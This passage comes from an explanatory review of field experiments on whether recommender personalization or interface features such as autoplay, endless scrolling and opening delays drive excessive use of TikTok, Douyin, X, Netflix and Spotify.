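Users who had seen the largest share of toxic posts before the experiment cut their viewing the most, by 23%. At the end of the experiment, Kalra asked 8,387 people how they spent their time. Among those with a stronger taste for toxic content, people given the random feed reported spending more time on other video apps than people with the normal feed. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06), and it relies on people's memory. If it is real, some of the viewing moved to other apps, and total screen time fell by less than time on TipTop.

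In the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues, daily limits also moved some use to other apps. Someone who switches from a dull feed to a more interesting one has not necessarily gained self-control.

Kalra interprets the drop in use as a sign that people value personalization because it saves them the effort of looking for posts they like. People with the random feed did search about 15% more often per post viewed, though searches led to only a tiny fraction of the posts they saw. On this interpretation, much of the lost time was time people were happy to spend. The experiment measured engagement, but not whether people regretted their use or would have chosen to limit it, so it does not show whether their use was excessive.

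### TikTok without its usual feed

The experiments on TikTok are far smaller but include questions about control and problematic use. They became easier to run in 2023, when TikTok gave users in the European Union the option of a less personalized feed. *The E.U. is getting a depersonalized TikTok algorithm* (Tubefilter, 2023) describes the option as part of TikTok's response to the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms.

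In *For you vs. for everyone*, Dekker, Baumgartner and Sumter (2025) asked 88 TikTok users to use their normal feed for a week and then a less personalized one for a week. Participants filled in a daily survey and sent screenshots of TikTok's own usage figures, so the study did not rely on their memory of how long they had watched. In the second week, participants opened TikTok less often and spent less time on it. They reported better self-regulation but enjoyed TikTok less.

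Comparing people with themselves removes differences between individuals, such as how much free time they usually have, but not differences between the weeks. Everyone had the normal feed first, and no group kept it for both weeks. If daily surveys and screenshots make people notice how much they watch, use could fall in the second week even with the same feed. An exam, a holiday or boredom with the study could also change the results. A parallel group that kept the normal feed would have revealed any such trend, and so would giving half the participants the feeds in the opposite order.

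The combination of better self-regulation and less enjoyment is also hard to interpret. People may have felt more in control because the less personalized feed stopped tempting them into videos they would regret, or because it had fewer videos they wanted to watch, which made it easier to stop. Dekker and colleagues call reduced personalization a promising but currently limited way to address uncontrolled use.

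Masciantonio and Gugushvili (2025) report a two-week experiment with 612 users in the EU in *What Tiktok Personalization Reveals About Human-Ai Interaction*. A control group used TikTok as normal while the other group turned personalization off, and both answered questions before and after (conference talk, *Lessons Learned from a Field Experiment on TikTok's Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2025). Turning personalization off significantly reduced problematic use but had no measurable effect on mental health or on hostility between political camps.

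This is the most direct evidence so far that personalization contributes to excessive use, and not only to use in general. The control group rules out most alternative explanations for the results of Dekker and colleagues. However, participants knew which feed they had. Those who believe algorithms are addictive may expect to feel less hooked without one, and that expectation can affect their answers to a questionnaire about problematic use. Two weeks may also be too short for a change in viewing habits to affect mental health.

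Masciantonio and Gugushvili also surveyed 500 people in the United States. Those with more personalized feeds felt more strongly that TikTok adapted to their preferences, and people who felt this tended to report better moods. In the European experiment, that feeling weakened when personalization was off. A feed that fits its user may therefore be both more pleasant and harder to leave, as one would expect if matching people's tastes adds both wanted and unwanted time.

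A brain-imaging study from 2021 compared people's responses to TikTok videos chosen for them with their responses to general ones. The personalized videos produced stronger activity in several brain areas, including one involved in reward. This is weak evidence about overuse, because any videos that people like more could have the same effect, however they were chosen. Brain activity during a set of clips also can't show whether someone would have kept watching for longer than they intended.

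### Logging out of Douyin

In the spring of 2022, researchers in China tested a cruder way of removing personalization. They asked some participants to log out of Douyin and others to stop using it, while a control group carried on as usual. The participants were university students and members of the general public. *A Field Experiment on Douyin Usage* (Gao, 2022), the study's registration, lists a treatment period of May 31 to June 26 and a planned 75 people per group.

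*Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* reports in its abstract that, after the four weeks, people who had gone without personalization used Douyin significantly less than the control group. They also rated themselves as more efficient at work or study and had a more negative attitude toward the app. Those who had given up Douyin completely showed no significant change in use afterwards, and their mental health was worse. Neither treatment affected cognitive ability or the polarization of opinions.

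Use was lower even after personalization came back, when a dull feed could no longer explain it. Weakened habit is one possible reason, as it was for the people whom Allcott and colleagues paid to cut back. But people who gave up Douyin entirely should have lost at least as much of the habit, and their use afterward did not change significantly.

The recommender may also have chosen worse videos because, after four weeks without data from someone's account, its information about their tastes was outdated. That would support Crook, since it would mean that continual learning helps to keep people watching. But the people who gave up Douyin also left their accounts unused for four weeks, so their recommendations should have become just as outdated.

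Only the logged-out group had spent four weeks with a less appealing Douyin. They may have discovered how little they liked the app without its recommendations, which would fit their more negative attitude. The contrast could also be due to chance. With about 75 people in a group, one effect can reach statistical significance and another can miss it even if the true effects are similar. Comparing the two groups' use directly would be a better test.

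Logging out also changes more than the ranking, because it cuts people off from their messages, the accounts they follow and the reactions to their own posts. Any of these may be a reason to open the app, so losing them would make the effect of personalization look too large. Logging out may also leave some personalization in place, since an app can respond to what a guest has watched in the past few minutes, and this would make the effect look too small.

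A larger trial with a similar design ran from December 9, 2024 to January 5, 2025. Its registration, Gao's *A Field Experiment on Douyin (TikTok)* (2025), gives a target of 750 participants, 250 in each group, and lists no results. The analysis plan, Gao, Gao and colleagues' *Algorithmic Personalization and Digital Addiction*, describes several improvements. Participants upload weekly screenshots of the time they spent in each app, which include time on Douyin as a guest and would show whether people switched to other short-video apps. A program checks eight times a day whether people in the treatment groups have logged in to their accounts, and those who follow the instructions to stay logged out earn an extra 10 yuan (about $1.40) a week. The payment doesn't depend on how much they watch, so it shouldn't reduce use by itself.

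Data collection was due to continue for four more weeks after the treatment. Participants would also rate whether Douyin's recommendations had become worse and less engaging after the first month. If use stayed low mainly among people who noticed this, the stale recommender would be the more likely explanation. If it stayed low among the others too, a change in attitude or habit would be more likely.

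Personalized feeds could also affect self-control. *The Impact of Algorithmic Recommendation on Time Preference* (Gong, Li and Zhang, 2025) describes experiments with students at Chinese universities, planned for about 300 people in the laboratory and 200 in a four-week field study. Students who turned off recommendations in their short-video apps became more patient in tasks that measure how people weigh earlier rewards against later ones. The effect came from men, which the researchers attribute to men's preference for more stimulating content. Less patient people should find it harder to stop watching for the sake of tomorrow, so a feed that reduces patience might lead to overuse that would not show up in the length of a single session. But the researchers registered the experiments two years after finishing them, and differences between subgroups, such as this one between men and women,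 can arise by chance.

### Chronological feeds

On Facebook, Instagram and X, researchers have usually replaced the recommender's ranking with a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta did this on Facebook and Instagram. People engaged less with both platforms, but their political attitudes did not detectably change, according to the summary in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026).

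Gauthier and colleagues ran an experiment on X in the summer of 2023 without the company's help. Users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one at the time, and about 76% of the participants were already using the algorithmic feed. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The study was completed by 4,965 people in the United States.

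The experiment therefore tested switching the algorithm on as well as off. The researchers combined several survey answers about use of X into one engagement score and measured the effects in standard deviations.

| Change of feed | Effect on engagement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological to algorithmic | +0.14 | 0.03 to 0.25 |
| Algorithmic to chronological | −0.06 | −0.12 to 0.01 |

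Among people who started with the chronological feed, 82% of those who switched to the algorithm said they used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed. Among people who started with the algorithm, the figures were 79% for those who switched to the chronological feed and 80.5% for those who stayed, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These effects can't be compared directly with the 35% drop on TipTop, though they look much smaller. The scores for X are self-reported, and the effects are measured in standard deviations, which don't convert into minutes. About 15% of participants also said they had not kept to their assigned feed most of the time, which makes the measured effect smaller than the effect of actually changing feeds.

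A more basic reason to expect a smaller effect is that a feed of followed accounts is still partly personal, because users chose the accounts. Someone who follows forty football writers will see plenty of football in any order. TikTok depends less on such choices. Kaplan and colleagues point out that it starts personalizing from signals such as how long someone watches a video, without first having them choose accounts to follow. Turning personalization off on TikTok therefore removes more of the match between feed and user.

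A recommender can also affect what people see after they turn it off, because they still follow accounts it led them to. Gauthier and colleagues found that people who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative political activists, whose posts the algorithm had promoted. In the chronological feeds these people would have seen, posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common than in the feeds of people who had never switched.

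This could explain why switching the algorithm on had a larger effect than switching it off, although for engagement the difference may not be real. Switching it on could have added as little as 0.03 standard deviations, and switching it off could have removed as much as 0.12. The people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment were also slightly older and used X more often than the others, and they may have reacted differently for reasons the survey did not cover.

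Besides being a better match for users, the algorithmic feed on X showed more popular posts, with an average of 13,212 likes against 2,781 in the chronological feed. It also contained more entertainment and less news. As on TipTop, the experiment removed popular content and personal content together. A chronological feed may also give people a natural place to stop, when they reach posts they have already seen, so switching to it may change the design as well as the recommendations.

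### The same interface with different content

Except for those using the logged-out app and the chronological feed, the experiments changed the content but left the interface largely the same. On TipTop, changing the content reduced time spent by about a third, which is strong evidence against an explanation based on design features alone. If endless scrolling and similar features determined how long people stayed regardless of content, the change should have made little difference.

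A drop in use without personalization is not evidence against the design-features explanation as a whole, which accepts that people need something they like to watch. TipTop's users still spent about 65% as much time in the app and viewed 86% as many posts when they were shown posts that were less popular and did not match their tastes. Endless scrolling may have kept them there, but so may habit or the search for a greeting to forward. To find out, researchers would have to remove endless scrolling as well, in a two-by-two experiment like the one described earlier. The existing studies cover only two of the four conditions, because everyone in them had the full set of design features.

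The studies also can't show how much each part of the recommender contributes to its effect, for the reason the invented apps A and B illustrated. Switching personalization off simultaneously removes the match to past tastes, the adjustment to recent behavior and any strategies the system has learned.

There is some evidence that a simple rule can keep people watching for longer, even when the recommender has no record of their tastes. In *WatchLens*, a small case study of such a recommender, people watched more videos per session and spent longer on them when the platform favored the category they were already watching. Total watch time per session increased the most. To measure what a learning system adds to this kind of rule, researchers have to compare recommenders, as they have at Netflix.

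Finally, a duller feed may reduce the use people want as well as the use they don't. Suppose someone uses an app for 100 minutes a day, the 31% estimate from Allcott and colleagues applies to it, and a random feed reduces the total to 65 minutes.

| | Wanted minutes | Excess minutes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal feed | 69 | 31 | 100 |
| Random feed, if excess use goes first | 65 | 0 | 65 |
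| Random feed, if both fall in proportion | 45 | 20 | 65 |
| Random feed, if wanted use goes first | 34 | 31 | 65 |

A study that recorded only total time would get the same result in all three cases. In the first case, switching personalization off would remove the excessive use and almost no wanted use. In the last, it would remove no excessive use, and nearly half of the remaining use would be excessive. Dekker and colleagues found lower enjoyment, which suggests that some wanted use disappears. Masciantonio and Gugushvili found lower problematic use, which suggests that some excessive use does too. Neither result shows how many minutes of each disappear.

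An experiment can also let people choose whether to turn personalization off. Douyin has a switch for this, and *How Different Information Nudges Influence Users to Disable Douyin’s Personalized Recommendation Algorithm* (Gao, Lyu and Meng, 2025) describes a planned trial in which 1,200 users would receive messages. Some messages would say that using the switch can help prevent overuse, others that it can broaden the information people see, and a control group would read about something unrelated. The researchers would then check who turned personalization off, how their time on Douyin changed and who later turned it back on. If many people turned it off and then back on, that could mean that personalization tempts them into use they had decided against, or that they had underestimated how much they would miss it. The planned surveys include questions to separate these two reasons.

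## Experiments that change autoplay, scrolling and other design features

Other researchers have changed the interface but left the same recommender running. If design features increase use regardless of what the recommender picks, removing them should reduce use. The clearest test so far involves autoplay on Netflix.

### Netflix without autoplay

As an episode ends, Netflix shows a button for the next one. If autoplay is on, the next episode starts after five seconds unless the viewer intervenes; otherwise, the viewer has to press the button. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) reports a trial of this setting by Brennan Schaffner, Marshini Chetty and colleagues at the University of Chicago.

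In the summer of 2023, researchers recruited 76 Americans who watched Netflix at least three times a week. A randomly chosen half turned autoplay off for 10 to 17 days, and the other half kept it on. A browser extension checked the setting, and participants shared viewing records they had obtained from Netflix. The researchers compared each group's viewing during the experiment with its viewing in periods of the same length from the previous six months, then compared the changes in the two groups.

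| Measure | Usual average | Effect of turning autoplay off |
|---|---|---|
| Watching per day | About 50 minutes | −21.0 minutes |
| Length of a session | 55.9 minutes | −17.6 minutes |
| Gap between viewings in a session | About 1 minute | +24.4 seconds |
| Time between sessions | About 18 hours | No significant change |

Both groups watched more during the trial than before it, probably because taking part made them think about Netflix. Viewing increased by 21 minutes less in the group without autoplay, so the first row doesn't mean that people went from 50 minutes to 29. Session length is easier to interpret because it stayed about the same in the control group and fell in the group without autoplay.

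The longer gaps between episodes add up to a minute or two per session at most, too little to explain the drop in viewing time, so people must have stopped watching sooner. At their usual rate of about 0.9 sessions a day, sessions that were 17.6 minutes shorter would cut viewing by about 16 minutes a day, which is most of the difference. Autoplay seems to have kept people watching once they had started, without bringing them back to Netflix any sooner.

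This experiment is the clearest case of a fixed feature raising use without a learned strategy. The five-second rule is the same for every viewer and does not adapt to their behavior. TV series made up 86% of participants' viewing time, and in a series the next item is normally the next episode. Both groups also had the same recommender for everything else.

The recommender probably still influenced which series people started. Netflix also often plays a trailer automatically after a film or the last episode of a series. Participants had already seen a trailer or another promotional clip for 60% of the new titles they started. If Netflix chooses these clips to suit the viewer, autoplay shows people recommendations as well as episodes.

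The sample limits how well the 21-minute estimate applies to other people. Light viewers reach the end of an episode less often, so autoplay has fewer chances to affect them. Schaffner and colleagues also excluded anyone who had turned autoplay off before, who may be those it bothered most. With 38 people in each group, the estimate is imprecise, and over 90% of them took part for only 10 to 12 days.

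The records also show what Netflix played, whether or not anyone was watching. Several participants said they fell asleep to Netflix or used it as background noise. Autoplay can keep episodes running after someone falls asleep, so part of the 21 minutes may be time when nobody was watching. Schaffner and colleagues consider the records a reasonable measure because they used them in the same way throughout, but the records probably overstate viewing more in the group with autoplay.

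It is also unclear how much of the viewing that participants gave up was excessive. Before the trial, 95% felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix, and 84% thought they watched a reasonable amount. Afterward, about half of those who had turned autoplay off planned to turn it back on, mostly for convenience, while about a third planned to leave it off. One participant in the latter group had noticed that pressing the button three times meant they were on their third episode. In *UChicago scientists study the hidden cost of Netflix’s autoplay*, Schaffner said that the five-second countdown hardly gives viewers time to reconsider what they came for.

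Allcott and colleagues propose that a feature is addictive if users would choose in advance to be without it. By that test, autoplay was addictive for perhaps a third of the group, or about 13 people, and a convenience for most of the others.

### Interrupting an endless feed

Researchers have mostly studied endless scrolling by adding interruptions to it. In *Can't Stop*, Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues (2026) installed an app on 104 people's phones for seven days. When someone had scrolled through short videos on TikTok, Instagram, Facebook or YouTube for 15 minutes without a break, the app randomly showed a pop-up suggesting a break, made the video gradually harder to see, or made the phone vibrate more and more strongly. The last two built up over three and a half minutes.

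People stopped scrolling soonest after the pop-up. But if they didn't act on it immediately, their opinion of it quickly worsened, while their ratings of the gradual visual change held steady for longer. The pop-up worked best for impulsive people, and the type of interruption made little difference for people who weren't impulsive. Because the app always used some interruption, the study can't show how much time any of them saved compared with none.

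Interruptions may also lose their effect with repetition. An earlier seven-day study of 72 people, *Scrolling in the Deep* (Meinhardt, Rietzler and colleagues, 2025), attributes this to prompts that appear regardless of what the user is doing. It found that sleepy people were more willing to accept a prompt but less likely to act on it, which makes it harder to reduce late-night scrolling with prompts.

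A few studies come closer to removing endless scrolling, but they measure other outcomes. In *Design Frictions on Social Media* (Ruiz, Molina León and Heuer, 2024), 30 people used a feed with endless scrolling and one that made them react to each post before they could see more. They remembered posts better with the second feed, though most found it frustrating. Meinhardt and colleagues also cite a test by Lee and colleagues that disabled endless scrolling along with other attention-capturing features. This reduced distraction by 21%, but because the features were disabled together, it's unclear how much of the reduction came from disabling endless scrolling.

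In *Designing for Control*, a master's thesis at the University of Turku, Lafitte (2025) kept the content constant by showing 82 people aged 18 to 25 the same set of about 50 TikTok videos in the same order. Two groups saw a warning every five minutes, and a third saw none. Those who saw warnings were less likely to feel that they had watched for too long. The platform did not record how long anyone watched. Participants estimated this in five-minute bands, and the groups' estimates did not differ significantly. The warnings also displayed the time spent so far, so the groups that saw them had better information for their estimates. The thesis is therefore evidence about how people felt, but not about how long they watched.

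The evidence on endless scrolling is much weaker than the evidence on autoplay. These studies suggest that endless scrolling makes people less attentive and that interruptions help some of them stop, but none measures how many more minutes a day people spend on an endless feed than on one with pages.

### Turning off notifications

A good experiment on notifications found no effect on use. In *Beyond the Buzz*, Dekker, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024) ran a randomized trial with 205 people, some of whom turned off their phone's notifications for a week. Phone logs showed no effect on how often people checked their phones or on total screen time. Those who turned off notifications also didn't report more control or less overuse. They felt that they checked their phones less out of habit, but they were more afraid of missing out.

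One possible explanation is that notifications can replace checking as well as cause it. Lukoff, Lyngs and colleagues (2021) note in *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* that some people check less when notifications are on because they rely on the phone to alert them when something happens. If turning notifications off makes these people check more and others check less, the average may not change.

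A week may also be too short to show an effect. If notifications helped to build a checking habit over several years, the habit could continue for a while without them. The trial covered phone use in general, so it could have missed a drop in the use of one video app that was offset by more use of other apps. Still, it gives little support to the idea that notifications are a major cause of heavy use from day to day.

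### A six-second wait

A much larger reduction came from making apps slower to open. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025) describes a trial with 269 teenagers aged 13 to 17. They installed a version of one sec, an app that steps in when someone opens social media on their phone. For two weeks it only recorded their use, which averaged 3 hours and 19 minutes a day. For the next four weeks, it did one of three things, depending on the group to which the researchers had randomly assigned each teenager:

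- The waiting group had to wait six seconds at each opening, then confirm that they still wanted to go in.
- The planning group had to say at each opening how long they meant to stay. When the time was up, they could leave or do a small task to get more.
- The reflection group had to answer two questions at every fifth opening, about why they were opening the app and how they felt.

The reflection group's use hardly changed. The other two groups changed as follows:

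| Compared with the first two weeks | Planning | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Total daily use | −31% | −36% |
| Number of sessions | −38% | −59% |
| Average session length | +27% | +40% |
| Minutes per day on TikTok | −44 | −51 |

For someone who used social media for three hours a day, these reductions amount to 56 minutes a day with planning and 65 with waiting. They appeared immediately and lasted the full four weeks, whereas the pop-up's appeal in the scrolling study was brief.

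Every group received an intervention, so each figure compares a group with its own earlier use. The reflection group still serves as a rough control. Its members had the same app during the same autumn and their use stayed about the same, so the season and being in a study probably explain little of the reduction in the other groups. A more serious limitation is that one sec covered only the phone apps each teenager had linked to it. The authority could not check whether they had linked them all, and some use may have moved to computers or tablets. The authority also ran the trial with one sec's developer.

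The average session may have lengthened because the wait prevented short visits, without anyone staying longer. Suppose a teenager makes six one-minute visits and four eight-minute visits, which average 3.8 minutes. If the wait prevents all six short visits, the average rises to 8 minutes although the other four haven't changed. Total use would fall by only 16% in this example, so the larger drop in the trial suggests that some long visits disappeared too.

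Participants opened social media about 50 times a day, so they could have kept all their usual visits by waiting a total of five minutes a day. Instead, they gave up roughly an hour of use. This suggests that they did not value many of the visits much once they had a moment to think. Their satisfaction with social media also stayed the same, which is hard to explain if they had lost an hour that they wanted.

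But their sense of control did not improve either, as it should have if most of the lost hour of use had been excessive. The waiting group reported only slightly less overuse. Planning reduced use by 38% among teenagers with high scores for social media addiction and by 23% among those with low scores. The effect of waiting differed less between high and low scorers.

These results fit the TikTok records that Yang and colleagues collected, in which the users most likely to be addicted stood out by how often they returned to the app. When someone taps the icon, the recommender has not yet chosen anything for that visit. It may have made earlier visits rewarding enough to form the habit, but the Danish trial shows that a brief obstacle can interrupt that habit without any change to the recommender.

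### Reasons to continue and chances to stop

Notifications and likes give people a reason to come back, while autoplay and endless scrolling mainly remove chances to stop. In these trials, restoring or adding a chance to stop reduced use more than removing a reason to return. Viewers watched less when they had to start each episode themselves, and teenagers used social media less when they had to wait and confirm each visit, but turning off notifications made no measurable difference. The comparison is rough because the trials covered different products and age groups. The wait was also new to the apps, so its effect can't be used to estimate how much any existing feature contributes to use.

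The Netflix trial also can't show that autoplay would add as many minutes to a feed of poorly chosen clips. On Netflix, the story can make people want to watch the next episode. On TikTok, one clip seldom continues the last, so whether people want to keep watching depends on what the recommender picks.

Autoplay may have both kinds of effect, making watching more pleasant as well as harder to interrupt. Kloker and Greif-Winzrieth, in *Design Triggers for Excessive Online Video Clip Watching* (2021), showed 186 people a funny clip followed by one of seven end screens. People reported more gratification when another clip started automatically than when they saw an ordinary page of suggestions. A screen that offered another video without revealing what it was had no significant effect, although the researchers doubted that it had worked as intended. However, the study measured opinions after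 a single clip, and an end screen that reminded people to reflect on the clip's value also raised gratification, contrary to what the researchers expected.

Users blame both the interface and the recommender. When Lukoff and colleagues asked 120 YouTube users what affected their control over their time, they named autoplay and recommendations as the main features that reduced it, and said search and playlists increased it. In design sessions with 13 users, people wanted more control when they had come for something specific, such as a recipe, but were happy with less when they wanted to relax. The same feature may therefore cause excessive use on one visit and welcome use on another.

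### Swipes as training data

The interface also determines what a recommender can learn. On a page of thumbnails, a user clicks on one video and ignores the rest, perhaps without noticing them. In a swipe feed, the user responds to every video, even if only by skipping it after two seconds. On their first active day, the TikTok users studied by Zannettou and colleagues started a new video about every 16 seconds. At that rate, a user would start roughly 110 videos in half an hour, while someone watching Netflix for that long may finish a single episode.

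More responses give the recommender more to learn from, and better predictions can increase use. *SWaT* (2024) describes a five-day test on a short-video platform with hundreds of millions of daily users. The researchers replaced a standard model of watch time with one based on a closer analysis of how people watch. Watch time and the number of videos watched both rose in the test, which focused on longer videos. Because the researchers changed the model and kept the interface the same, the test supports the claim that better predictions can increase use, but not the claim that more responses improve predictions.

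The extra data can also be harder to interpret. If a video starts by itself and plays to the end, the viewer may have enjoyed it or may have left the room. A recommender trained on automatic playback may therefore learn which videos people fail to stop rather than which ones they would choose. A click is a clearer sign of interest. The *WatchLens* case study replaced the automatic swipe from one video to the next with a choice of recommended videos to click on, to observe what people deliberately selected.

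A design feature can therefore increase use directly, by removing a chance to stop, and indirectly, by improving the recommender's predictions. A small trial will mostly miss the indirect effect. Suppose swiping adds 10 minutes a day directly and another 5 because everyone's swipes improve a shared model. If researchers remove swiping for 1% of users, those users still get recommendations from a model trained on the other 99%. Their use falls by 10 minutes a day, plus any further drop because the model has less data on their own tastes. Removing swiping for everyone would eventually reduce use by 15 minutes a day.

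The indirect effect depends on a recommender that learns. If people spend less time on a platform after it removes a design feature, part of that drop could therefore support Crook's explanation, even though nobody changed the algorithm.

### Changing the interface and the algorithm together

None of these studies varied both the interface and the recommender while measuring time spent, as the two-by-two experiment described earlier would.

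Penn State's *User control of autoplay can alter awareness of online video 'rabbit holes'* describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 394 people to 12 versions of a video site. The versions differed in autoplay (always on, optional or absent), topic (jogging or meal preparation) and whether the videos became more extreme. Among people who usually watched few online videos, autoplay that they could not control increased the feeling of going down a rabbit hole, even when the videos were not extreme. This shows that an interface can change how people experience the same content. But the researchers had fixed the video sequences in advance, so no recommender responded to viewers, and everyone watched four one-minute videos, so viewing time could not vary.

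A far larger test at the video platform Dailymotion examined the choice of videos but not autoplay. In *Every Article Deserves a Video* (2026), tens of millions of visitors to publishers' websites saw randomly chosen videos for ten days, while a similar number saw videos that matched the article on the page. Matching increased watch time. To measure deliberate interest, the researchers analyzed only pages where visitors had to press play. The same comparison on pages with autoplay would have shown whether good matches matter more or less when videos start by themselves. But unless Dailymotion had also randomized autoplay, other differences between the two kinds of page could have distorted the answer.

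*WatchLens* can assign interfaces and recommendation methods separately, so outside researchers could use it to run a full two-by-two experiment. Its first study had 30 participants, who all used the same interface. The full experiment would need many more, because detecting an interaction between two causes takes about four times as many people as detecting an equally large effect of one cause.

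## Experiments that compare simpler recommenders with ones that learn more

Companies routinely test one version of a recommender against another, and some of their experiments resemble the ladder of comparisons described earlier. In the closest match, Netflix researchers compared the company's current system with three simpler ones.

### Four recommenders in a model of Netflix

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, fitted a model of viewers' choices to the records of about two million American subscribers over 35 days in early 2025. They then used the model to estimate what people would have watched with a simpler recommender, without showing anyone its recommendations.

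In the model, each person either watches one of about 7,000 titles on a given day or watches nothing. Every title has a score for that person:

score = match with present taste + bonus for being recommended + chance

The model estimates a person's current taste from the titles they have watched, and the bonus depends on where the title appears on the homepage. If S is the sum of e^(match + bonus) over all titles, the chance that the person watches anything that day is S/(1 + S).

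Suppose there are only two titles, with match scores of −1 and −2. Without recommendations, the chance of watching something is 33%. A bonus of 1 for the better match raises it to 53%, but the same bonus for the other title raises it to only 42%. A recommender that knows people's tastes therefore gets more viewing from the same space on the screen.

The bonus is hard to estimate because Netflix recommends titles to people who would probably have watched them anyway. Zielnicki and colleagues compared people with similar histories whose recommendations differed, partly because Netflix varies some recommendations at random to learn. They then checked the model against a separate five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million users. In each group, Netflix showed more titles of one kind, such as films, and fewer of the others. The model predicted fairly well how viewing would shift,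 including how much would be lost (its predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual changes).

With the current system set at 100, the model gives these results:

| Recommender | Engagement | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | 84 | |
| The most popular titles, the same for everyone | 88 | 4 |
| Matrix factorization | 96 | 8 |
| Current system | 100 | 4 |

Matrix factorization matches lists of numbers for users and titles, much like the normal recommender on the Indian app TipTop. Netflix used a system based on it about ten years earlier. Newer systems also use the order in which people watched things, among other improvements.

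Popularity accounts for 4 of the 16 points that the current system gains over random titles, older personalization for 8 and newer methods for 4. Methods at least a decade old could therefore provide three quarters of the gain, which favors the rival explanation. As with TipTop, Crook could reply that older personalization also learns from users, but it neither plans ahead nor needs to adapt during a session. If such simple methods provide most of the gain, the more agent-like properties can explain at most the last 4 points, which also include the effects of every other improvement since.

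The 4 points may be too high, because Zielnicki and colleagues used a plain, untuned version of matrix factorization, and a well-tuned one might have come closer to the current system. The 16 points may be too low, because the model assumes that people would keep trusting recommendations that had become random. The experiment that checked the model also made much smaller changes than replacing the whole recommender, so the model's estimates for a full replacement are extrapolations.

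"Engagement" in this study means the chance that someone watches anything on a given day. It excludes how long they watch, which could hide a large effect, since Kalra's random feed reduced time in the app by 35% but logins by only 6%. The study also doesn't measure excess, because a person who watches one episode counts the same as a person who watches six and regrets it. Zielnicki and colleagues make no precise claims about whether users are better off.

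### Selection, targeting and exposure

The model can also be used to ask why people watch the titles Netflix recommends to them. Zielnicki and colleagues compared the chance that someone watches a title recommended to them with the chance that an average user watches it without a recommendation. They divided the difference into three parts, which are easiest to see with invented numbers:

| Chance of watching a title | Not recommended | Recommended |
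|---|---|---|
| Average user | 1% | 2% |
| User whom Netflix picks for this title | 6% | 12% |

The share of users who watch differs by 11 percentage points, from 1% to 12%. Five of those points come from selection, because the users Netflix picks were already more likely to watch (6% against 1%). One point comes from exposure, the effect of recommending the title to the average user. The other five come from targeting, because a recommendation adds 6 points for the users Netflix picks but only 1 point for the average user.

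For a typical recommended title on Netflix, selection accounts for 51.3% of the difference, targeting for 41.9% and exposure for 6.8%. With matrix factorization, the three shares would be roughly equal. Newer methods therefore seem to be much better at finding the people whom a recommendation will influence.

These percentages are not shares of the 16 points of engagement. Selection describes people who were likely to watch the title anyway, so it isn't an effect of the recommendation. Targeting adds viewers to one title, but some of them would otherwise have watched another, and their switching doesn't raise total viewing. That may be why targeting can improve so much while the newer methods add only 4 points. The size of the targeting share also depends on the model's formula, which gives all users the same bonus for a title in a given position, so people respond differently in the model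 only because their tastes and other options differ.

A randomized experiment on MovieLens, a noncommercial site that recommends films but doesn't show them, supports the point that exposure alone does little. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (2022), Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues randomly divided the 750 films that best suited each of about 1,000 users into three groups. Over six months, users watched about 1.2% of the films that the site neither recommended nor asked about. Asking users for their opinion of a film, which drew attention to it without recommending it, raised that share by 0.2 percentage points, while recommending it raised the share by 1.8. The researchers conclude that a recommendation works partly by telling people that they would probably like the film. A recommender can therefore increase use by helping people choose, without exploiting a weakness.

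### Two months of improvements at Netflix

A second Netflix study, *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026), reports an experiment with 8.56 million subscribers that ran for 60 days from February to April 2025. One group kept the recommendation system as it was at the start. The other received every improvement that Netflix released during the experiment, such as new model designs, new data about titles and different weights for users' actions.

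| Measure | Effect of the improvements |
|---|---|
| Hours watched | +0.37% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |
| Number of plays | +0.62% |
| Number of different titles played | +1.2% |
| Titles watched for at least 30 minutes, or to the end, on the first day | +1.3% |
| Positive ratings | +0.57% |

For someone who watches 50 minutes a day, 0.37% is about 11 seconds. But this gain came from only two months of work. If every two-month period for ten years had added 0.21% to the days with a play, the total would be about 13%, three times the choice model's 4% estimate for newer methods. The difference may arise because these two months were unusually productive, because the benefits of such improvements overlap or fade, or because the choice model underestimates what newer methods add.

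The improvements got people to try more titles, but the titles they tried were no better suited to them on average. The share of titles that people watched for at least 30 minutes fell slightly, as did the share they rated positively. Aridor and colleagues suggest that better recommendations led people to play some extra titles that they liked less than their usual choices. People can enjoy a film less than their favorites and still be glad they watched it, so these extra plays aren't necessarily a sign of excessive use.

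The experiment also does not test continual learning, because engineers made the improvements, and Netflix had tested each one separately before including it. To find out what continual learning adds, Netflix would have to stop retraining one group's recommender on new viewing data and keep everything else the same.

### Fixed matching on other services

Other companies have tested the lower steps of the ladder. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, by Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, reports an experiment at Spotify in the spring of 2019 on 852,937 paying users who had never streamed a podcast there. For two weeks, a row near the top of the app's home screen offered them ten podcasts. One group saw podcasts that a neural network had chosen using each person's music listening and demographic details. The other saw the podcasts most popular with people of the same sex, age group and country.

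In a Spotify test, personalized recommendations increased the number of podcasts streamed per person by 29% compared with non-personalized ones. Spotify chose both sets of recommendations before the test and never updated them, so neither flexibility nor learning during the test can explain the increase. All of the increase came from people who would not otherwise have tried a podcast. Those who would have listened anyway streamed slightly fewer podcasts with personalization.

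The result shows that fixed taste-matching can attract people to something new, which is different from making them overuse it. The effect shrank quickly after the two-week test ended, so there is little sign that better recommendations created a habit. But the row disappeared as soon as someone streamed or followed a podcast, so the recommender had little chance to create one. The 29% applies only to podcasts, and Holtz and colleagues did not measure whether people spent more time on Spotify overall.

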